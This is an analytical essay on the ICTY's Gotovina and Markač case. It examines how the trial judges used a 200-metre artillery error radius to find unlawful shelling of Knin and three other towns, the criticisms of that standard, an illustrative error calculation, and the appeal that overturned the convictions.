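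In a footnote, the judges wrote that if inaccurate weapons had caused misses of up to 700 metres, they would have had to consider whether an army may use such weapons against targets inside a town. That question had decided the Zagreb case, but the judges did not answer it here because they had already found that the crews meant to hit the outlying areas. An answer might have given the prosecution a second basis for conviction, one that did not depend on where the crews had aimed.

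### The same radius in three smaller towns

The judges applied their discussion of accuracy at Knin to the other towns, although the firing distances differed. The guns that shelled Benkovac were about 19 kilometres away, and those that shelled Gračac about 23.

The judges considered other explanations for shells that landed outside the radius. An older Croatian list of sites in Benkovac placed the police station some 150 metres south of its real position, and the judges accepted that crews might have aimed at the wrong spot and hit a house nearby. They also excused shells that struck the firemen's hall, at least 500 metres from any target Rajčić had named, because the hall was on the same list and contained defence offices. But they found no such explanation for the shells that hit two factories and a cold store about 700 metres from the nearest target, or a pine wood at least 500 metres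 away. In Gračac, they relied on several shells that had landed near private houses in two places, about 300 and 800 metres from the nearest target.

The judges had the least evidence for Obrovac, where they had no reports from the units that shelled the town and could establish only a few impacts. They excused a hit on a cinema because it was about 150 metres from the police station, which the army might have targeted. They counted hits on a health clinic and a factory against the army. The clinic was 200 to 300 metres from the nearest target, so by the lower estimate it was right at the edge of the 200-metre radius. The factory was about 450 metres away. "One or more" shells had struck each site, so the crater evidence against the army may have come from only two shells.

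### How the judges read the rest of the evidence

After deciding that crews had deliberately fired at areas without military targets, the judges returned to the order of 2 August. They rejected Rajčić's explanation as inconsistent with the impacts and concluded that the order meant what it appeared to mean. They treated the vague firing reports, which had proved nothing by themselves, as further support for this reading. But they had already relied partly on some of those reports to conclude that the distant shells were deliberate, so the reports and the impacts do not independently confirm each other.

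Several people who had been in Knin also testified that shells had fallen all over the town and seemed indiscriminate. IWPR's *Knin "Randomly Targeted" in Operation Storm* quotes a former UN logistics officer, a retired Canadian colonel, who described "random shelling during random time periods" and admitted he was no artillery expert. But the judges themselves had accepted about ten places in Knin as possible lawful targets, so crews aiming carefully at all of them could have given witnesses much the same impression.

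The finding on Martić depended least on the 200-metre standard. Crews fired 12 shells at his flat between 7.30 and 8 am on 4 August, and an unknown number that evening at another place where they believed he was. Both places were in residential areas about 25 kilometres from the guns. Rajčić admitted that the chance of hitting Martić was very slight and said the aim was to harass and pressure him. The judges accepted that Martić's home was a military target but found the risk to civilians excessive compared with the advantage the army could expect. This resembles the reasoning in the earlier cases, because the judges considered what these guns were likely to do in those surroundings. However, they treated the shelling of Martić as one example of disregard for civilians and used it mainly to support their conclusion that the army had attacked the town as a whole.

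The last major piece of evidence was the transcript of a meeting at Brioni on 31 July, where Croatia's president, Franjo Tuđman, planned the operation with senior commanders. Tuđman wanted to leave the Serb civilians "a way out" and spoke of striking Knin with artillery "for complete demoralisation". Gotovina replied that many civilians were already leaving, and that if the pressure continued, only those who could not leave would remain. Rajčić, who was at the meeting, denied that Tuđman and Gotovina had said some of the words attributed to them.

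These remarks are suggestive but do not amount to an order to shell civilians. An army can leave an escape route open to drive people out or to keep them away from the fighting, and "pressure" could refer to a military advance. Gotovina also assured Tuđman at the meeting that the army could attack Knin very precisely without hitting the UN camp. The judges wrote that they were considering the transcript "in light of subsequent events", and the first of those events was the shelling they had already found unlawful.

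### From craters to prison sentences

The judges concluded that the army had treated each of the four towns as a target, which made the shelling an indiscriminate attack and an unlawful attack on civilians. The more serious charges relied on that finding.

Deportation means forcing people across a border from a place where they are lawfully present, without grounds permitted under international law. About 14,000 of the 15,000 or more civilians in Knin left on 4 and 5 August. The judges found that fear of the shelling was the main reason, and that an evacuation order from Martić late on the first day had little or no influence because people were already leaving. But lawful shelling also frightens people into leaving. The judges relied partly on the deliberate fire on civilian areas and partly on the Brioni meeting to infer that the crews and commanders meant to drive the residents out. They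 counted at least 20,000 people deported from the four towns.

The findings of unlawful shelling depended heavily on the Impact Analysis. People also fled Kistanje, Polača and several villages after shells landed in or near them, but the judges had too little evidence of how many shells had fallen and where. They could not rule out that the crews had aimed at military targets, so they did not find that the shelling of these places was unlawful or that it had deported anyone.

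The deportations were central to the judges' finding of a joint criminal enterprise. Under this legal doctrine, people who share a criminal plan and contribute significantly to it are responsible for the crimes committed under it. The judges found that Tuđman, the defence minister and others had planned to remove the Serb civilians permanently. They relied on the Brioni meeting, the mass flight and later property laws that hindered the Serbs' return, but also found that the leaders had achieved the removal "to a large extent" through the unlawful attacks. Gotovina had ordered the shelling of Knin, Benkovac and Obrovac, and Markač had ordered the shelling of Gračac. The judges held that each man's order was by itself a significant contribution to the plan, and they also faulted both for failing to deal with crimes by their men.

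Membership of the enterprise made the two men liable for more than the shelling. In the weeks after the attack, Croatian soldiers and special police murdered Serb civilians and looted and burned down their homes. The judges found that these crimes were a foreseeable result of the plan, though not part of it, and convicted both men of them too. Measurements of how far shells had landed from military targets thus helped to make Gotovina responsible for shootings in villages where no such measurements had been made. On 15 April 2011 the judges sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Markač to 18, and acquitted Čermak.

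## The case against 200 metres, the replies, and a worked calculation

The 200 Metre Standard first appeared in the judgment. In the ICTY's *Appellant's Brief of Ante Gotovina* (2011), the defence complained that nobody had raised such a limit during the trial, so it had no chance to question the experts about it. It also pointed out that the prosecution had argued Croatian artillery was too imprecise for these towns, which by the prosecution's account held few or no military targets. The judges instead found plenty of military targets and, as the defence read them, treated the artillery as so precise that any shell landing more than 200 metres from one must have been meant for civilians.

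### The experts and their ties to the defence

On 4 November 2011, a law clinic at Emory University in the United States brought together military lawyers from outside the case to discuss the judgment. According to International Law Observer's *IHL Experts Analyze the Legal Issues and Implications of the Gotovina Trial*, the case mattered to them because it was apparently the first in which a court had assessed complex decisions about firing artillery at a range of military targets in populated areas. They also thought this kind of fighting, between evenly matched forces with limited equipment, was much more common than war with precision-guided weapons.

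*On Determining Whether Artillery Fire Was Directed at Civilians Purposefully* (Chesney and Blank, 2012) lists the four main criticisms in the group's report. Blank directed the Emory clinic. The group accused the judges of imposing what amounted to strict liability on commanders who attack lawful targets in populated areas, misapplying the rule of proportionality, ignoring the defending side's duty to take precautions, and failing to understand how complex targeting is.

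On 13 January 2012 twelve experts, including Blank, asked to file a brief as friends of the court (outsiders who offer the judges advice). According to SENSE's *American Experts*, they argued that military practice had never established a 200-metre limit and that the standard was "inconsistent with operational reality". They added that a miss rate of only 4 per cent was no evidence that Gotovina meant to hit civilians. Another of the twelve, the retired major general Walter Huffman, concluded in his article *Margin of Error* (2012) that the judgment should be set aside, partly to protect civilians in future wars.

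The critics were a small, overlapping group, and some had ties to Gotovina's defence. Ina Vukic's *Criticism of the April 2011 ICTY's Gotovina Decision* (2012), a blog post sympathetic to the generals, says that six of the twelve signatories had taken part in the Emory roundtable. Geoffrey Corn, who also signed, had testified for Gotovina at the trial. The prosecution said another signatory, Eric Talbot Jensen, was "a Defense Expert Consultant" for Gotovina. The defence denied that Jensen had ever advised it and said that the phrase, from his CV, referred only to consultations about the brief.

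Prosecutors urged the court to reject the brief. tportal's *ICTY prosecutors recommend rejecting legal and military experts' brief* (2012) quotes them as saying it raised "phantom concerns which form no part of the Judgement". SENSE's *Prosecution Urges Judges to Reject American Experts' Brief* reports that they also objected because large parts of it repeated trial testimony. According to SENSE, the defence replied that the twelve experts had 290 years of military experience between them and that their findings largely matched its own arguments, which probably made them look less independent.

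The Appeals Chamber refused the brief on 14 February, mainly because it concentrated heavily on facts and evidence that the parties were already arguing about, according to the ICTY's *Decision on Application and Proposed Amicus Curiae Brief* (2012). The experts had also attached three reports that the defence was separately trying to introduce as new evidence. The defence wanted to add six documents in all about the artillery fire and the 200-metre figure, according to the ICTY's *Decision on Ante Gotovina's and Mladen Markac's Motions* (2012). The judges also had "some additional concerns" about objectivity because the experts had not disclosed Corn's role or explained Jensen's.

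Stephanie Carvin, a scholar of international relations, objected in Duck of Minerva's *More on Gotovina* (2012) that the judges had dismissed the brief on technicalities, including its length. The judges had excused the length and considered the whole document, but Carvin was right that their refusal left open the main question of whether 200 metres was the right distance. The experts' ties are a good reason to check their facts, but they have no bearing on that question.

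The claim that armies don't use a fixed 200-metre standard is hard to fault. At the appeal hearing in May 2012, the prosecution defended 200 metres as reasonable on the trial evidence, which is different from saying that any army uses it. The transcript, the ICTY's *Appeals Hearing* (2012), also records a prosecutor explaining that gunners work out their margin of error by consulting firing tables, factoring in the weather and calculating how likely they are to hit the target. The margin varies with the gun, the range and the day, so a fixed radius would be of little use to them.

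### Strict liability and the burden of proof

Strict liability means punishing someone for a result without proving fault. The accusation is wrong if taken literally, because the judges inferred intent and accepted innocent explanations for some of the shells, such as the wrong location given for the police station on the Benkovac list.

The criticism is stronger as a complaint about the burden of proof. The defence brief lists other reasons why a shell might land more than 200 metres from a known target: the weapon's normal error might be larger than that, the gun or shell might have malfunctioned, someone might have made a mistake, or the crew might have fired at a target that Rajčić did not know about or that no surviving document mentioned. The prosecution had to rule out all of these, but in practice the accused had to point to a military target nearby.

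The railway fuel store in Knin is a good example, because an army can use fuel. At the hearing, the defence said that the judges had treated the area around the store as civilian merely because of its distance from known targets, and had never asked whether the store served civilian purposes.

The defence was less convincing about the field in front of the UN compound. It presented maps showing that if the crews had been firing at a nearby monastery, about half the field would have been an acceptable place for shells to land, and it called this absurd. But the judges were trying to find out where the crews had aimed, so relying on Rajčić's testimony about the monastery was sensible.

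The prosecution's main answer was that the standard was generous to Gotovina. That is true for shells that landed within 200 metres of a military target, since crews may well have aimed some of them at homes. But this leniency does not make up for treating too many of the more distant shells as unlawful.

The critics also worried about future wars. Gotovina's lawyers wrote in the *Notice of Appeal of Ante Gotovina* (ICTY, 2011) that the standard was so exacting that it "renders lawful warfare impossible for military commanders". The Emory group made a related point about the defending side. Under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, defenders should avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. If attackers risk prison for ordinary misses, a force that puts its headquarters among homes gains some protection, and a commander who selects targets carefully may be no safer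 from conviction than one who does not.

The argument about hiding among civilians is weaker than it looks, because under Article 51 attackers keep their duties to civilians even when defenders break theirs. The 200 Metre Standard also put defenders who hid among civilians at a disadvantage in one respect, because it excused shells that fell on the nearly 13 hectares around each military target in a town. Defenders who spread their command posts among homes would have enlarged the area that an attacker could hit without suspicion. The argument about deterring careful commanders is stronger, because a commander can't plan around a radius that judges choose 16 years after the attack.

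### Five per cent or fifty

The critics relied heavily on the share of shells that had landed outside the radius, which the Emory report put at "just under 5%". The report said that the judges had inferred criminal intent from these shells. In the defence brief's calculation, Croatian forces fired about 1,205 shells into the four towns, and the judges presumed that crews had aimed about 1,140 of them, or 94.5 per cent, at military targets, which leaves about 65.

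The prosecution replied that the true figure was 50 per cent. According to SENSE's *Prosecution*, prosecutors said that the judges had established the exact landing points of only 154 shells, and that 77 of these had hit civilian areas. They said the defence had assumed that all the other shells fell within 200 metres of a military target.

The prosecution was right about that assumption. Nobody knew where about 1,051 of the shells had landed. On the crater evidence alone, the share of all shells that landed outside the radius could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if these all fell inside it, to about 93 per cent, if they all fell outside.

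To justify its figure, the defence argued that the presumption of innocence required the judges to presume that each shell was aimed at a military target unless the prosecution proved otherwise. That is a good reason not to hold an unlocated shell against the accused, but it does not show that the shell landed near its target. The defence therefore could not use unlocated shells as proof that the gunners were 95 per cent accurate.

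But 50 per cent is also a poor estimate, because it assumes that the located shells were typical. The prosecution had some support for that assumption. It told the appeals judges that witnesses agreed the fire was spread evenly across Knin, and at least six of those witnesses were serving or retired officers. But the defence said an investigation by UN military observers had found only three to five shells outside the immediate vicinity of military targets. The court was also more likely to hear about shells that landed near foreign observers.

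The 50 per cent figure also depends heavily on one witness. Murray Dawes, travelling through Knin in a UN armoured vehicle, estimated that up to 40 shells landed near the European monitors' building. The defence brief says that a colleague in the same vehicle did not confirm this, and that other witnesses mentioned no more than two shells there. It adds that Dawes described mortar fire, that Croatian mortars were out of range of Knin that day, and that Serb forces had a mortar position close to the building. The prosecution's 77 presumably includes these 40 shells, since the judges accepted them. Without them, the share falls to 37 of 114, about a third.

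The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller found broader problems with the Emory report. In *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report (Updated)*, published on Opinio Juris, he objected that the report does not cite a single paragraph of the 1,372-page judgment. The report also said that the verdict rested entirely on the attack on Knin, although the judges also relied on the attacks on Benkovac and Obrovac. Heller considered this a serious omission because supposed accidents are less likely to be accidental when they form a pattern. In an update, he said that Corn, the defence's own witness, had described the judgment much more accurately elsewhere.

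Heller's correction is fair, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. A commenter replied that only two shells in Obrovac and 13 of 150 in Benkovac were questionable, and that ten of those 13 had fallen in a forest. The judges also used the same radius in every town, so if it was too small, it would have produced the same false pattern each time.

Heller's most useful point concerns a cold store and a factory in Benkovac that were on a Croatian target list, although the judges found that neither had any military use. If crews fired at these buildings because they were on the list, the judges could tell where the crews were aiming without using a radius. They would still have to decide whether a commander could honestly have believed that the buildings helped the enemy.

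### Thirteen shells beyond 400 metres

The defence also counted the misses using Leslie's 400 metres as the limit. On that basis, the notice of appeal puts only 13 of at least 1,205 shells outside the limit, or about 1 per cent. Five of the 13 landed in Knin.

This count also treats every unlocated shell as a near miss. The 13 shells are about 8 per cent of the 154 that were located. The prosecution also objected that the defence wanted to use Leslie's distance after objecting to his evidence on accuracy at the trial. The defence also wanted to leave out his conclusion that the fire was indiscriminate, which he described as "all over the place".

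A 400-metre margin of error would also not explain the shells that landed at the hospital and the cemetery in Knin. A prosecutor told the appeals judges that they would need a 700-metre margin to excuse all the shelling, and that no evidence supported one.

The prosecution added that if the artillery was that inaccurate, its commanders knew it, and firing it into towns was itself a sign of intent, citing the ruling on Martić's rockets. Under this argument, claiming a larger error helps the defence excuse a stray shell but makes the choice of weapon harder to defend. But the argument would have required the judges to decide whether an army may use such weapons in a town, which the trial judges had expressly left open. The defence also objected that the prosecution was now arguing a different case, about disproportionate attacks.

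### How many misses to expect from random error

These percentages are not much use unless we know how many shells would miss by 200 metres if the crews aimed only at military targets. The following calculation is an original illustration and was not part of the case. Suppose that crews fire 900 shells, the minimum number fired at Knin, and that each shell's error in range is random, independent of the others and normally distributed. The trial judges never said what kind of figure Rajčić's range error of 70 to 75 metres was, so the table shows results for three possible meanings of 75 metres.

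| Meaning of 75 metres | Expected beyond 200 metres | Beyond 300 metres | Beyond 400 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable error | About 65 | About 6 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | About 7 | 0.06 | Less than 0.001 |
| Maximum error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first row, 200 metres is 2.67 probable errors, or 1.80 standard deviations (2.67 × 0.6745). About 7.2 per cent of a normal distribution lies farther from the centre than that, counting both directions, which is 65 of 900 shells.

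The expected number of innocent misses therefore ranges from none to 65, depending on what the 75-metre error means, which the judgment doesn't define. The judges counted at least 50 shells outside the 200-metre radius in Knin. Careful crews could have produced that many by chance if 75 metres is a probable error, but even one is suspicious if it is a maximum.

This does not explain the 50 shells, because the distances do not fit. If 75 metres is a probable error, about 59 of the 65 misses should fall between 200 and 300 metres from the target, and about six should fall farther away. In the judges' list, 47 of the 50 shells landed about 300 metres or more from the nearest target. Without the 40 that Dawes reported, seven remain at that distance, close to the expected six. But five of those seven, the hospital and cemetery shells, landed at least 450 metres away, where the expected number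 is 0.05.

The full distribution of errors therefore shows much more than a cut-off, which puts a shell that lands 210 metres away in the same category as one that lands 700 metres away. On the same assumptions, the first is an ordinary miss, but the second is practically impossible without another cause, such as a wrong setting or a different target. An expert who had done this calculation could have told the judges which few shells needed explaining.

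### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest omission is systematic error. Suppose a wrong setting centres a 40-shell volley 300 metres beyond the target. About 33 of the shells will land more than 200 metres from the target. A calculation that assumes independent errors would give this a probability near zero, although one mistake is enough to cause it. A single error may also explain all four shells at the hospital.

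The evidence gives only a rough idea of how large such errors could be. The defence added Konings's highest figures, 55 metres for the gun itself and 60 for each of four outside factors, to get 295 metres. This worst case assumes that every error is at its largest and pushes the shell the same way. If the errors are independent, they combine as √(55² + 4 × 60²), or about 132 metres. Both totals are for a different gun at a much shorter range than at Knin, and errors from the weather usually grow with range.

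Range alone can change the share of shells that land within 200 metres of a target. The 2017 report for the ICRC gives figures for 155-millimetre guns. If the pattern of impacts is circular and centred on the target, those figures imply that about 95 per cent of shells land within 200 metres at a range of 15 kilometres, but only 31 per cent at 30 kilometres.

The calculation also measures each miss from the target the crew was aiming at, while the judges measured from the nearest target they knew of. In a town with many targets, a shell that misses its own by 300 metres may land next to another and look accurate. For example, if a town of three square kilometres had ten military targets whose 200-metre circles did not overlap, the circles would cover about 42 per cent of the town, and a crew firing at random would still place about 42 per cent of its shells inside them. With 400-metre circles,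 almost any shell that hit the town would fall inside one. The defence's count of 13 shells is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### From a miss rate to intent

Even a perfectly measured miss rate would not give the probability that a crew meant to hit civilians. In the imaginary town, suppose that careful crews place 7 per cent of their shells outside the circles, and crews firing at random place 58 per cent there. If careful crews fire 900 shells and the others fire 100, about 63 shells from careful crews and 58 from the others land outside the circles. A shell outside the circles is then slightly more likely to have come from a careful crew. If each group fires 500, only about one outside shell in nine comes from a careful crew. To interpret a stray shell, the judges therefore also need an estimate, based on orders, witnesses and other evidence, of how likely the crews were to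 be firing at random.

This is why the dispute over 5 and 50 per cent mattered. If only 5 per cent of the shells landed outside the radius, that would be strong evidence against the finding that the army had treated Knin as a single target, whereas 50 per cent would support the finding. But a commander could be guilty even if few shells landed outside the radius. If crews deliberately fired 45 of 900 shells at a hospital, that would be a grave crime even though those shells made up only 5 per cent of the total.

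Both sides accepted that other evidence mattered, but they emphasised different parts of it. The prosecution told the appeals judges that intent depended on Gotovina's orders, statements and behaviour, which stayed the same whether the margin of error was 200, 400 or 1,200 metres. The defence stressed that the trial judges had not found that shelling killed or injured any civilian in the four towns. When the presiding judge, Theodor Meron, asked how there could be so few casualties after hundreds of shells, the prosecution answered that the charge did not require proof of deaths, and that at least seven witnesses had described what they thought were civilian bodies in Knin.

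The Appeals Chamber had also asked both sides whether the finding of an unlawful attack could stand if the conclusions about the craters were wrong. The prosecution said it could. The defence said nearly every other inference against Gotovina depended on the 200 Metre Standard.

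## The appeal: why the number fell and what the dissenters objected to

On 24 April 2012, almost three weeks before the appeal hearing, the Appeals Chamber sent both sides four questions that followed the trial judges' reasoning from the impact sites to the convictions. It asked whether the trial judges had erred in using a 200-metre range of error and, if so, whether their conclusions about the impact sites could stand. It then asked whether the finding of unlawful attacks could stand without those conclusions, and whether the finding of a joint criminal enterprise could stand without unlawful attacks.

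Hina, the Croatian news agency, reported that the chamber denied expressing any view on the merits. Markač's lawyer Goran Mikuličić still said the questions prompted "some optimism". According to SENSE, the chamber also warned both sides not to present new arguments at the hearing. The prosecution did so anyway and lost an important point as a result.

At the hearing on 14 May, the presiding judge, Theodor Meron, called the 200-metre question "sort of overarching in this case", according to the ICTY transcript. He asked the prosecution whether shells that landed far from military targets could have landed there by error. Judge Patrick Robinson asked Gotovina's lawyer, Gregory Kehoe, whether the chamber had to acquit if the evidence had a reasonable innocent explanation, even if the trial judges' finding was also reasonable, and Kehoe said yes.

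Appeals judges at the tribunal normally overturn a finding of fact only if no reasonable judge could have made it and the mistake caused a miscarriage of justice. But if the trial judges applied a wrong legal standard, the appeals judges state the right one, apply it to the evidence where necessary, and ask whether they themselves are convinced of the finding beyond reasonable doubt. The dissenters complained that the majority had followed neither procedure.

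### Two errors that all five judges accepted

The Appeals Chamber ruled on 16 November 2012. In paragraphs 58 to 61 of the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), the appeals judges could not find the origin of the 200-metre figure. The prosecution had suggested it was the largest possible error, but the trial judges had not justified it that way. The appeals judges saw "no obvious relationship" between the testimony and the figure.

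None of the three witnesses who testified on accuracy had given the 200-metre figure. Konings had described a gun firing from a much shorter distance than the guns in the case, Rajčić's estimates were far below 200 metres, and Leslie's was 400 metres.

The appeals judges also noticed that an objection the trial judges had made to Leslie's 400 metres applied to their own 200 metres as well. The trial judges had discounted Leslie's figure partly because it did not clearly account for factors such as wind and air temperature. But Rajčić did not appear to have considered those factors either, and the trial judges did not try to show that 200 metres accounted for them.

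The trial judges made the problem worse by using one figure for all four towns. They made no findings about the wind at any of the towns, and the firing distances they did establish differed by as much as eight kilometres. For Obrovac, they established neither the firing distance nor the type of weapon.

The appeals judges did not think the prosecution's failure to provide detailed evidence on these factors excused the gap in the analysis. They considered evidence especially necessary here because the accuracy of artillery in particular conditions is "a highly technical subject".

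They concluded that the trial judges had adopted a figure that no evidence supported and had failed to explain how they arrived at it. Either error can occur without the other. If Konings had testified that 99 in 100 shells from these guns land within 200 metres at these distances, and the judges had adopted that figure without citing his testimony, it would have had evidence behind it but no explanation. If they had instead published a careful calculation using guessed wind speeds, they would have explained the figure without having evidence for it. An appeals judge can sometimes repair a missing explanation by finding the support in the trial record, but an explanation cannot make up for missing evidence.

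The appeals judges classed the missing explanation as an error of law. They never said whether adopting a figure without evidence was an error of law or of fact, which gave the dissenters grounds to object.

Meron wrote in a separate opinion that all five judges agreed the trial judges had erred in deriving the 200 Metre Standard. Judge Carmel Agius, who dissented from almost everything else, agreed with both criticisms. Judge Fausto Pocar did not dissent from these paragraphs but described the standard as generous to Gotovina.

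The chamber rejected the defence's complaint that it had no notice of the 200-metre limit during the trial. It held that a method of weighing evidence is not a fact that prosecutors must set out in the indictment, and that trial judges do not have to put their provisional findings to witnesses. Judges may therefore first set a figure in their judgment, provided that evidence supports it. The ruling is legally defensible, but it gives up a simple safeguard. If someone had asked Konings about 200 metres in court, the judges would probably have learned that the answer depended on the gun and the distance.

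### The dispute over moving targets

A shell that lands far from any headquarters or barracks may have been aimed at vehicles or troops that the crew spotted during the fighting. The judgment calls these "targets of opportunity". The trial judges had ruled out this explanation for the suspicious shells in Knin, and the appeals judges found, by three votes to two, that ruling it out was unreasonable.

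The evidence was thin on both sides, and the trial judges concluded that it did not establish whether the Croatian army had artillery observers with a view of Knin. Croatian soldiers had watched the town through binoculars in the days before the operation, and the army had 22 artillery observation points in the mountains. During the bombardment a shell hit a police car, and on the second day Serb tanks and trucks drove past the UN compound. But the army's artillery reports did not mention observers, and Rajčić testified that the Croatian positions had no clear line of sight to the town before the operation.

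The majority thought that uncertainty should have helped the accused, because the prosecution had to exclude the possibility that crews were firing at vehicles and the trial judges had left it open. At the hearing, Gotovina's lawyer Luka Mišetić had also argued that Leslie and, he believed, Dawes saw bracketing fire, in which a crew lands shells beyond and short of a target and then closes the gap. Bracketing requires someone to watch where the shells fall.

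Agius answered that, apart from the police car, the limited evidence of Serb army or police movements did not relate to the monitors' building, the hospital, the eastern outskirts or the field by the UN compound. People sheltering from shells are not reliable witnesses to passing trucks, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that there were none. Still, the majority's doubt rested only on the possibility that Serb army or police vehicles had been at those sites.

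Agius also accused the majority of a contradiction, arguing that guns accurate enough to hit a moving police car should not miss fixed targets with known coordinates by hundreds of metres. This argument is less persuasive, because one hit among at least 900 shells could be luck, and a crew firing from a map cannot correct its aim as a crew with an observer can.

All five judges agreed that moving targets could not explain the shells that hit Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac, because there was no evidence of such targets in those towns. This made the majority's next step harder to justify.

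### Without the number, no unlawful shell

Meron, Robinson and Judge Mehmet Güney formed the majority. In paragraph 64 they called the distance from a target "the cornerstone and the organising principle" of the Impact Analysis. They said that the trial judges had, without exception, treated shells inside the 200-metre radius as evidence of a lawful attack and shells outside it as evidence of an indiscriminate one. This slightly overstates what the trial judges did, since they had held the shells in the field by the UN compound against the army despite the barracks across the road.

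The majority then found that, without an established range of error, the craters did not exclude the possibility that crews had aimed every shell at a lawful target. A larger error might account for the many shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target, and the scattered positions of those targets might account for the spread of fire across Knin.

The majority acknowledged the trial judges' finding that a few shells in Knin had landed too far from any identified target for plausible error to explain. But they considered this finding inadequately supported once they had rejected the 200-metre standard, and they added that crews might have been firing at vehicles. Together, these points raised reasonable doubt about even the most distant shells.

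This reasoning is strongest for the shells near the monitors' building, which landed about 300 metres from the nearest target. Without knowing how accurate the guns were, a judge cannot safely call a 300-metre miss deliberate. The reasoning is much weaker for the shells outside Knin. The majority had accepted that there were no moving targets in Gračac, so only error could excuse the shells that landed about 800 metres from the nearest target there. The majority cited no evidence that the guns could miss by that much. Like the trial judges, they did not distinguish near misses from distant ones, but they excused both.

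In a footnote, the majority pointed out that by Gotovina's count only 13 shells fell outside Leslie's 400-metre margin, and that the prosecution had not rebutted this. But those 13 shells fell beyond the largest error any witness had given, so they were the evidence that most needed an answer.

### From the craters to the acquittals

The majority next asked whether the remaining evidence could prove an unlawful attack without the craters. They took it piece by piece:

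- **Gotovina's order of 2 August.** The instruction to put the towns under artillery fire was a short passage in an order that runs to 20 pages in translation. Konings had said that soldiers might read it as permitting random fire, and Corn had said that it was open to several interpretations.
- **The firing reports.** The trial judges themselves had considered them inconclusive except in combination with the craters.
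- **People who were in Knin.** Many had little artillery training, and some might have mistaken explosions outside the town for explosions inside it.
- **The Brioni meeting.** Gotovina had said that if ordered to strike Knin, "we will destroy it in its entirety in a few hours". The majority accepted that this gave some support to the charge, but thought it might describe what the army could do, not what it planned.
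- **The shelling of Martić's home.** The trial judges had called it disproportionate without a concrete assessment of the military advantage or any finding on damage and casualties.

The majority held that, even taking all this evidence together, no reasonable judge could have found an unlawful attack proven beyond reasonable doubt.

The majority then reversed the finding of a joint criminal enterprise. It regarded the unlawful shelling as the main basis for finding that Serb civilians had been deported, and therefore that there had been a plan to deport them. Without the finding of unlawful shelling, the majority thought the talk at Brioni of leaving civilians a way out could have referred to a lawful effort to reduce casualties. It also thought Croatia's later laws against the Serbs' return did not show that anyone had forced them to leave. The trial judges had convicted both men of every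 crime, including the murders and looting, as members of the enterprise, so the majority overturned all the convictions.

Judges can sometimes uphold a conviction on a different legal basis, and the chamber had asked for further arguments on this after the hearing. The majority found reasonable doubt about whether Gotovina was guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by his soldiers. They declined to search the evidence in Markač's case because doing so would have turned the appeal into a second trial. Agius would have convicted both men as superiors who failed to control their subordinates.

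A retrial would have allowed the prosecution to call an artillery expert on the actual guns, distances and weather. Robinson considered one but rejected it because Gotovina had already spent about seven years in custody and Markač eight and a half, a new trial would be long and expensive, and the events were 17 years old. These are good reasons to spare the accused another trial, but without one, nobody would ever establish the margin of error central to the case. The majority acquitted both men and ordered their immediate release.

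### Agius: an unknown limit is still a limit

Agius objected most strongly to the idea that, without the 200-metre standard, the judges knew nothing about accuracy. The testimony of Konings, Rajčić and Leslie was still in the record, and nobody had discredited it. Agius argued that it showed, at the very least, that the farther a shell lands from a lawful target, the less likely the crew was aiming at it. He argued that it also suggested very few shells would miss by more than 400 metres through inaccuracy alone, the distance Leslie had given for a first shot, before a crew has corrected its aim.

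Shells had landed beyond 400 metres in all four towns: near the hospital and the cemetery in Knin, at factories in Benkovac and Obrovac, and near a house in Gračac. Agius wrote that a reasonable judge could rely on these impacts, especially as at least 900 shells had hit Knin in a day and a half and the trial judges had found no resistance coming from the town. He argued that the majority was not entitled to "raise the margin of error ad infinitum", because then no court could use craters to prove an indiscriminate attack unless someone had first established an exact margin.

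A court that cannot say whether a gun's error limit is 250 or 450 metres may still be able to rule out an error of two kilometres, just as a doctor who does not know a child's exact age can be sure that the child is not 40. The court can usefully ask how large an error would explain where a particular shell landed, and whether the evidence makes an error of that size plausible. The majority never asked this about the shells that landed 700 or 800 metres from a target.

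Agius's 400-metre figure also has problems. Leslie had called 400 metres acceptable for a first shot, which doesn't make it the largest possible error. Agius also relied on the army's coordinate system, which let crews plot a target to within a metre, but an exact map reference doesn't stop a shell from drifting in the wind.

Measurements from outside the case show how much the answer depends on distance. A 2017 report on indirect fire for the ICRC, which the judges did not have, gives errors for 155-millimetre guns. Konings considered this type comparable to the Croatian 130-millimetre guns. If the shells land in a circular pattern centred on the target, the report's figures imply the following shares of misses.

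| Firing distance | Beyond 200 metres | Beyond 400 metres | Beyond 700 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kilometres | 5 per cent | Less than 0.001 per cent | Practically none |
| 30 kilometres | 69 per cent | 23 per cent | 1 per cent |

The guns that shelled Knin were 25 to 27 kilometres away. If the error grows steadily between the two distances in the table, about 12 per cent of shells fired from 26 kilometres would miss by more than 400 metres, and about one in 700 would miss by more than 700 metres. On these figures, Agius was wrong to treat a 400-metre miss as very unlikely, though an unintended 700-metre miss would still be rare.

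But Rajčić gave a much smaller figure, 75 metres. Even if that is a probable error, misses of more than 400 metres in range should almost never happen by chance. Whether Agius was right about the 400-metre shells therefore depends on which figure better describes these guns and crews. Only expert evidence could have settled that, and the prosecution had not provided enough of it.

Agius also objected more broadly to the majority's method. He said they had isolated each piece of evidence, found it ambiguous and discarded it, when they should have asked whether all of it together could convince a reasonable judge. He found it "quite staggering" that they disposed of the crater evidence in three paragraphs, when the trial judges had spent more than 200 pages on the evidence and findings about the attacks. This is a serious criticism, because several ambiguous facts can add up to proof if they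 are at least partly independent. But the trial judges had interpreted the order and the firing reports in the light of the craters. Agius also went further than necessary in writing that no reasonable judge could have disagreed with the trial judges. To uphold the convictions, he only had to show that a reasonable judge could have agreed with them.

### Pocar: what should replace the number?

Pocar regarded the 200 Metre Standard as a legal tool, a presumption of legality that the trial judges had used to test Rajčić's account of the order. In his view, if it was the wrong tool, the appeals judges had to name the right one and apply it to the evidence, or send the case back to the trial judges. They did neither. He asked whether the majority would have preferred 400 metres, then added, "A 100-metre standard? A 0-metre standard?" Agius similarly thought that the majority had a duty to set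 its own margin of error or another standard.

This demand is partly mistaken. How far a gun scatters its shells is a factual question, and appeals judges who chose a new figure without evidence would have repeated the error they had just condemned. The rule that an attacker must aim at a specific military objective already supplied the legal standard.

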